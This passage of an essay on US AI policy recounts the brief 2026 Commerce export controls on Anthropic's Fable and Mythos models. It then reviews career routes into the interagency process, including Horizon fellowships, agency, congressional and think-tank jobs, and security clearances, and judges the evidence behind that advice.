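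The two sides disagree about why this happened so quickly. A source close to Anthropic said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable's export a security threat, and the company described the weakness as narrow. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Trust was already low. According to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond a government-approved list.

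Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One is a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had often used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. But the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown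 points out that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Kessler confirmed to Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and said it didn't need one. He denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call and said the department had evaluated the model's risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's model-testing centre.

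Treasury received the warning, the NSA had wanted controls, the White House took part in the calls and Commerce signed the letter. But State, Defense and Energy did not have the formal right to object that they have over an ordinary chip sale. State had a stake because allied countries lost a tool they were using for cyber defence. A reviewer might also have asked whether Anthropic could tell foreign users from American ones, which would have exposed the main practical problem with the order.

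The best defence of the letter is that officials needed to act quickly. If they believed that anyone could use Fable to plan cyberattacks, they could not wait 39 days for recommendations. The 2022 letter to Nvidia was also fast and private, but by then the departments had spent more than a year on the policy and the president had approved it. The 2026 letter came before any agreed policy on foreign access to AI models.

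Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks failed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but keeping the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited the company's progress and its promise to work with the government on model release standards, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Because he removed the requirement instead of granting licences, these users didn't have to apply, and State, Defense and Energy had no applications from them to review.

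Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government did not explain how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

The letter may affect companies that never receive such a letter themselves. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing system, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

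## Learning the process and judging what the knowledge is worth

Newcomers can learn about the interagency process from career guides. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a free site, emergingtechpolicy.org, that profiles individual federal agencies. The site's guide to AI jobs in the executive branch uses chip export controls as its case study of coordination between agencies. An audio edition of the profiles, *US Federal Agency Profiles*, covers each agency's work, its main offices and how to get a job there. The NSC episode has a chapter on managing the interagency process.

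### What the guides advise

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, putting a policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. It counts interagency politics as part of that work, along with getting the details right and drafting language that holds up. An idea has no effect until someone in government writes it into a bill or an enforceable rule.

This is plausible, but 80,000 Hours offers little evidence for it. Its most detailed example is a pair of opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. Better coordination between agencies wouldn't obviously have fixed that.

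A second guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, suggests choosing where to work by asking whether an office controls money or rules directly or, if not, whether it can reliably influence the offices that do. BIS has direct control, while OSTP has only influence. Formal powers are easy to look up, but informal ones are harder to see from outside, so 80,000 Hours advises readers to talk to people who have worked in or near the office.

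Kori Schake and William Wechsler add more support to the case for process in *Process Makes Perfect*, a Center for American Progress report written for Trump's first transition. They interviewed former national security advisers, cabinet members and senior staff from both parties, who generally agreed that a bad process can ruin a good policy. Schake and Wechsler also concluded that analysts who have never made policy often underestimate this. But they chose some interviewees for their interest in procedure, and most had spent years running the system.

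The chip controls provide more direct evidence. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that several former officials considered Tarun Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination central to making the strategy happen. These are colleagues' opinions, but they at least connect the skill to a particular result.

### Ways to learn it

A fellowship pays someone from outside government to work in a policy office for a limited time. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's standard programme. In June 2026, Horizon added a Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced people into federal offices quickly. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists its conditions. Applications for both closed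 last summer.

| Horizon programme | Typical experience | Annual pay | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tank, 6 months |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agency, Congress or think tank, 12 months, renewable |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | Agency, Congress or think tank, 12 months, renewable |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Executive branch |
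| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | $250,000 or more | Executive branch |

Horizon's standard fellowship starts with three months of part-time remote training, which covers how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. Fellows then choose which host organizations to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews. Past fellows have worked at the Department of Commerce, the State Department and the Senate Commerce Committee.

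Junior fellows can't work in an agency, so the people with the most to learn about the interagency process won't see it from inside. The standard programme is also slow. People who applied by August 2026 will start work in the summer of 2027, and the list of agencies that matter for AI has recently changed faster than that. The Rapid Response Fellowship is quicker, but it requires US citizenship, and Horizon wants people who can contribute from their first day.

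Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which is a good record for a career programme. The figure doesn't show whether the alumni changed any policy, or how much the fellowship helped them get those jobs, since Horizon picks strong candidates who might have found them anyway.

**Agency jobs.** An agency is the best place to see how a department forms its position and decides whether to clear someone else's draft. Getting hired can take months, and there are strict rules even for the format of an application. Fellowships avoid many of these hurdles. An agency post can also lead to the White House. In O'Connor's *National Security in the Modern Age*, a former NSC lawyer recalls that most of the council's legal team were on loan from departments. He had worked with the team while at the Justice Department and joined it in 2015. There are probably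 fewer such openings since the NSC cuts.

80,000 Hours generally advises against a junior civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. The advice makes sense for someone who wants influence soon, but it seems too harsh for someone who wants to learn the process, because junior officials do much of the work before the first committee meets.

80,000 Hours gives mixed advice on working at the Defense Department. One guide lists it among the especially promising options, while the other warns of "significant potential for harm" and notes that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many jobs there, without explaining what the harm would be. People with moral objections to military work should take those objections seriously, but avoiding the department would also mean giving up a role in export licensing and in the NSA's work on frontier models.

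**Congress.** Congressional offices often require only a bachelor's degree, and a good intern can reach an influential policy job in two or three years. Some posts are open to green card holders. Staff learn how Congress funds agencies and questions their leaders, but they don't take part in interagency clearance. The work is nearly always partisan. Entry-level pay is low, weeks of more than 60 hours are common, and junior staffers cover many subjects besides AI. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* says technical expertise counts for less in most congressional jobs than in agencies or think tanks. Congress was also doing little on AI before the November 2026 midterms; Axios' *AI+ Government* described it as "frozen" while the administration took the lead.

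**Think tanks.** Many think tanks hire non-citizens, and some run short programmes for people changing careers. According to Rutgers, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offered a three-month fellowship in 2026 with a remote option and a stipend of $15,000 or $22,000. Researchers learn to write for officials and get to know some of them, but they work at a distance from decisions. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, said that if we judged think tanks by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time". Junior researchers do sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration.

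Party ties matter on several of these routes. Donating to or working for one party can shut a person out of political appointments under the other. Civil service jobs are formally nonpartisan.

### Security clearances

Only US citizens can get a security clearance, and most White House jobs need one, as do many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Past drug use or worrying foreign ties can make it harder to get. The Washington Center, which runs internships in the capital, gives these averages:

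- Secret: 3 to 6 months.
- Top secret: 6 to 12 months.
- Top secret with access to specially restricted intelligence, plus a polygraph test: 12 to 18 months or more.

The NSA often requires the last of these, which makes it one of the slowest agencies to join, even though it has one of the most important jobs in the June 2026 order. A new clearance could take longer than a 12-month fellowship. According to Horizon, some work at the Energy Department, CAISI and parts of Treasury is unclassified. Someone without a clearance who wants to start soon should look first at that work, and apply for cleared jobs at least nine months ahead.

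### Working from outside government

An outsider can use the same knowledge to send a proposal to the office that can act on it. Suppose a researcher finds that Chinese companies are renting restricted AI chips from data centres in the Gulf, and she wants every export licence for such a data centre to require reports on its customers. BIS issues the licences, and Defense's licensing staff can recommend conditions on any application they review. OSTP might like the idea, but it doesn't issue licences. She should send BIS and Defense the exact wording of the condition, her evidence, and an estimate of what compliance would cost, because Commerce is likely to ask for one.

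Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, has seen experts get the process wrong. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* newsletter in May 2026 that experts may not know which congressional committee to approach or who actually makes the decisions. They can then seem not to take a staffer's time seriously and lose the credibility they earned in public. He would ask someone with experience for advice before a first meeting. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations aren't unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington. Dean Ball already had a White House job when he sought out former Office of Science and Technology Policy staff from every administration since Clinton's second term.

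Specific public comments can also influence policy. Ball told Statecraft that groups representing dairy farmers gave him views on AI he would never have thought of. He wanted a section on agriculture in the Action Plan but left it out because he didn't have enough proposals he felt sure about. A well-developed proposal in a public comment might have changed that decision.

Horizon also runs shorter programmes. Its Career Accelerator is remote and part-time, with up to $100,000 in funding. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) recommends it to people including academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation hold a three-day workshop. People who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or with OSTP, CAISI and a House committee on China, according to Harvard FAS Career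 Services' *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

### Is the advice right?

Almost all the evidence for this advice is testimony, much of it from people with a stake in the answer. Horizon Institute for Public Service runs some of the fellowships that its guides recommend, although its *Policy Fellowships* (2025) also covers programmes run by others. The sources also overlap. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Horizon's site and to Statecraft, and the original idea for Statecraft came from Tom Kalil, whom 80,000 Hours has interviewed about his years in the White House. Their agreement that process matters should therefore count as fewer than four independent opinions. Nobody in this group has compared people who knew the process with similar people who didn't.

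Recent events also suggest that personal access to the president matters more than knowing procedural details such as who chairs the Deputies Committee. Nvidia's chief executive appealed to Trump in person before the H20 ban was lifted, and David Sacks reportedly delayed an executive order that was ready to sign.

Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, told Schake and Wechsler in an interview for the Center for American Progress that presidents get the process they deserve. Schake and Wechsler conclude that a president will go around any formal system that doesn't suit the way he makes decisions. A practitioner therefore has to learn how the current president decides, as well as how the committees work.

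Very few readers of a career guide will have direct access to the president, and his decisions still leave the agencies with work to do. Madeleine Albright, a former secretary of state, warned that agencies left out of a decision "either sit on their hands" or do something the White House doesn't want. Access probably does decide the questions Trump cares about personally, including chip sales to China, but it is much less useful for the thousands of licence applications he will never hear about.

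Guides to the agencies also go out of date quickly. The audio editions of Horizon's agency profiles date from November 2024 for the NSC, before Trump's changes, and March 2024 for Homeland Security. Horizon admits that some of its guides are "a little outdated" and expects its June 2026 survey to age too. Contacts also go out of date. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that a series of longtime BIS officials left within a year of Trump's return.

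The procedures have lasted much longer than the lists of offices. The licence review and the NSC's committee levels are both more than 30 years old. A newcomer can learn these from a guide and ask current staff about everything else. But even the old rules need checking against practice, as the licensing backlog shows.

A stronger objection is that the government lacks AI experts far more than it lacks people who know how government works. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. Horizon says that some agencies with important tasks under the June directives have only a few full-time AI staff, if that, so one more expert can greatly expand what an office can do.

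Ball's experience is the best reply. He knew what a KV cache is (a store of earlier results that helps a language model write faster), but he said this didn't help him get an intelligence agency to do anything. Chilson sees a related problem in engineers who expect laws to work like code. When he warns them that a state attorney general might read their definition of AI differently, they ask why anyone would, and he answers that the attorney general has different motives.

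Still, the objection is right about what gets people hired. A generalist who knows the committees but not the technology has less to offer than an AI security expert. 80,000 Hours itself says people learn much of the institutional knowledge on the job, so an expert with an offer from CAISI should take it now and learn about clearance there.

Ball also doubts that government is a good place to develop ideas. Officials work to very short deadlines and can't publish a half-finished proposal to get feedback from critics. In his view, "You have to come in with ideas fully baked." Someone with an unfinished idea might therefore do better at a think tank or university than in a junior government job.

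This is good advice about when to enter government, but it doesn't make the process less important. Ball arrived with his ideas ready, and negotiation was still most of his work on the Action Plan. An outsider who knows which agency would have to carry out a proposal, and under what legal authority, can address many likely objections before anyone in government reads the draft.
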